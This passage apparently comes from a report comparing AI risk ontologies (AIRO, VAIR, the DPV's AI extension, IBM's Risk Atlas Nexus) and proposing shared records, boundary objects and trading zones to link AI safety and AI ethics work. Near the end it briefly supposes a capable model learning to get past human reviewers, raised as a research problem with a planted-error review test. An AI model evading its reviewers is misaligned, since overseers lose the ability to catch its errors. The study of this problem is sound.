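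AIRO partly reconciles the two older definitions of risk. Like ISO 31000, it defines risk as a state of uncertainty, but it includes only uncertainty that could cause harm, which is closer to the AI Act. It also separates a consequence, which affects objectives, from an impact, which affects people, society or the environment. The bank could record the cost of refunds as a consequence and a customer's week without money as an impact. AIRO's "risk control" includes measures that reduce consequences, such as offline backups, which Bengio and colleagues' definition of a safeguard excludes.

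*AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)* would cause the bank more trouble because it defines a capability as something that "enables realisation of the system's purposes". Writing code fits this definition, but writing exploits doesn't, because it serves none of the bank's purposes for the assistant. The bank would have to record the assistant's most worrying capability somewhere else, perhaps as a source of risk. It could still store the test score, because AIRO lets users attach measurements to a system.

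AIRO has no class for residual risk or for its acceptance, and it has a place to record severity but no scale for it. A companion vocabulary, VAIR, fills in AIRO's classes with examples, including 118 purposes but only 20 risk controls and five impacts. AIRO's documentation also mistakenly requires the relation for where people use a system to point to a hardware platform. If the ontology's code has the same error, software that draws conclusions from it would apply the rule literally and classify the bank's head office as hardware.

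The Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV) began as a way of describing how organisations process personal data under EU law. A community group at W3C, the organisation that sets web standards, maintains it and has added much of AIRO and VAIR to it. *AI Technology Concepts* (Golpayegani and Pandit, 2026) describes the DPV's AI extension, which is not a W3C standard. The extension separates a technique, such as a neural network, from a capability, such as recognising faces, and from a purpose, such as checking who is unlocking a phone. Exploit writing fits better in this extension than in AIRO, because a capability only has to achieve a technical goal. But listing a capability doesn't show how well the system performs it. Golpayegani and Pandit list four security attacks, all on AI models, so none covers a thief using a model to attack a bank.

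The DPV is the only one of the three with a class for residual risk. W3C's *Risk and Impact Assessment* (2024) defines it as the risk remaining after "mitigation" or "treatment", which doesn't settle the old disagreement about insurance. It gives residual risk its own likelihood and severity, and W3C also provides scales for likelihood. An early draft, W3C's *Risk Extension for DPV*, listed risk acceptance, risk owner and risk criteria as concepts to add.

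*Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system, now called AI Atlas Nexus, that links nine existing catalogues of risks. A user describes a planned use in ordinary language, a language model suggests which risks apply, and the user reviews the suggestions. The system then shows related risks from other catalogues, along with controls and tests.

Vejsbjerg and colleagues take their definition of risk largely from AIRO and the DPV but leave out likelihood and severity. IBM's *Class*, the specification for a risk entry, has no field for either. IBM provides both fields for incidents, which it defines as risks that have materialised or are doing so. In Nexus, the bank's possible theft is therefore a type of risk with no estimate of its size. The specification does let a risk entry name a capability the risk requires, unlike an earlier version, IBM's *ai-risk-ontology*.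 IBM's list of classes and fields has none for residual risk or its acceptance.

| Concept | AIRO | DPV and its extensions | IBM's Nexus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Yes, if it serves the system's purpose | Yes, as a technical goal | Yes, linked to risks |
| Deployment context | Domain, purpose, place, users, people affected, level of automation | Purpose, data, people and organisations involved | Description of the use, plus tasks and domains |
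| Severe harm | Severity and victims, with no set level | Severity, with no set level for "severe" | Severity of incidents only |
| Safeguard | Controls that detect, reduce or remove a risk | Mitigation measures linked to risks | Controls and recommended actions |
| Residual risk | No class | Yes, with likelihood and severity | No class |

All three projects lack fields the bank needs to make its decision. They can be extended, so the bank could add its own fields for the accepting party and the review date, but another company's software wouldn't recognise them.

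Golpayegani and colleagues tested AIRO and VAIR on one made-up system and two real ones. They also found that 22 of the 63 studies citing their earlier AIRO paper reused the ontology, as did 8 of the 58 citing their earlier VAIR paper. IBM's work on Nexus is among the studies that reused it. This reuse shows that other researchers find AIRO a useful starting point, but not that a developer and a bank could exchange records with it. Golpayegani and colleagues focused on AI systems because the AI Act has a different process for general-purpose models, which are the models that developer safety frameworks cover.

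### One vocabulary or a translation table

With a single central vocabulary, translating between nine catalogues requires writing and maintaining nine tables, instead of the 36 (9 × 8 ÷ 2) needed to translate directly between each pair. A single vocabulary also makes it easier to add up risks across companies, and new employees have only one set of terms to learn.

The people who would use a shared vocabulary can't all change their terms. A developer in California has to report what the state's law calls catastrophic risk, and its European lawyers have to use the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Even a vocabulary built around a single law is hard to keep current. Golpayegani and colleagues worked through seven versions of the AI Act between 2021 and 2024 and found that the main concepts hardly changed while the more specific ones kept growing. They therefore moved the specific ones out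 of the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) and into the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR). Their experience supports having a small common core, with separate lists that each field can revise.

IBM combined both approaches. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes a single source of information meant to give people a shared vocabulary. Organisations can also bring their own catalogues and map them to the others, because many have already sorted their records under existing definitions.

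A translation table should show how closely two terms match. Nexus can mark a match as exact, close, related, broader or narrower. IBM's atlas links its entry for hallucination (a model's false output) to NIST's "confabulation" and to "overreliance" in a list from OWASP, a software security group. Confabulation is nearly a synonym, but overreliance is only related, because it is a mistake by the person who believes the output. A bank that treated all three terms as equivalent might buy a more accurate model and assume it had also dealt with careless reviewers.

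Catalogues can also group risks differently. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) points out that IBM sorts risks by where they arise in a system's life, such as its input or output, while regulators sort them by the kind of harm, so one IBM entry may correspond to parts of several legal categories. The paper promotes a rival classification, though Nexus also includes it.

A more basic limit of translation is that it can't supply information nobody recorded. If the developer didn't record whether the refusals were on, no translation table can convert its 2 per cent into the bank's 20 per cent. A single vocabulary would have the same problem if it defined the terms without specifying which fields to record. The best arrangement is probably a common set of fields with local names. The bank could keep saying "control" and the developer "safeguard", provided both recorded which failure the measure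 prevents and the evidence that it works. This requires less agreement than a single vocabulary but more disclosure, and developers may be reluctant to publish details that would help attackers.

### Working together without full agreement

Sociologists and historians of science have studied groups that cooperated without sharing definitions. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer wrote in 1989 about the early decades of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, where biologists depended on amateur collectors and trappers. The museum's director had collectors record standard information about each specimen, including where and when they caught it. These records let the groups work together even if the trappers had no interest in evolution and the biologists didn't know how to set a trap. Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary objects" for things like these, which each group can use for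 its own purposes but which stay stable enough for all of them to recognise.

The bank's record could work in the same way. The developer would fill in the capability fields, the bank's security team the deployment context, and an assurance engineer the evidence about safeguards. They could do this without first agreeing whether risk means uncertainty about objectives or the probability and severity of harm. But a boundary object can also hide a disagreement that matters. For example, a military buyer might wrongly assume that a developer uses "safety case" in the same sense as engineers do. Although a museum can tolerate some disagreement about what a specimen is for, a risk owner has to know exactly which residual risk they are accepting.

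In his 1997 book *Image and Logic*, the historian of physics Peter Galison described how theorists, experimenters and instrument builders often understood their shared subject differently but could still agree on how to exchange particular results and techniques. He called the places where they did this "trading zones" and compared the simplified language they used there to a pidgin, which traders develop when they have no common language. A pidgin can grow into a full language if enough people come to use it.

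The four-part multiplication is a pidgin in this sense. An AI safety researcher can supply the model's success rate, a security officer the number of attempts, an engineer the failure rate of the safeguards and a finance director the loss, without any of them adopting another's theory of risk. But the multiplication cannot show when two safeguards depend on the same account, so its users would soon need a richer language.

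Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, apply similar thinking to the split between AI safety and AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination and injustice. They describe four ways the two sides deal with each other: attacking the other's legitimacy, refusing to engage, working side by side on separate agendas, and "critical bridging", which means mapping disagreements while looking for work to do together. They argue for bridging through shared problems, without first trying to reconcile the two sides' values.

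Their argument also suggests a risk in using translation tables. When groups divide the work, with one handling fairness and the other alignment, they can miss problems that belong to both. A table that let each group keep its own words could make them more comfortable with that division. To find out where their entries conflict, they would have to use the table on a common task, such as filling in one record for one system.

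Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. Ethics researchers focused more on injustice and existing harms, and safety researchers on anticipating risks from AI capabilities, but both were concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The comparison relied on titles and abstracts. All the ethics papers came from two conferences, and most of the safety papers came from a selected list of laboratories and individuals. The comparison didn't cover corporate risk officers or assurance engineers as separate groups, so extending the argument to them is a reasonable guess.

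Human review of AI output would be a good shared problem. The Spanish officers who trusted a low score and the bank's programmers who approve faulty repairs fail in much the same way. An ethics researcher would want to know who gets hurt, a safety researcher whether a capable model could learn to get past reviewers, and an engineer how many errors reviewers miss. All of them could use the same test, in which someone plants known errors and counts how many reviewers catch. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh expect work on shared problems to eventually bring the communities closer, but they did not study whether it does.
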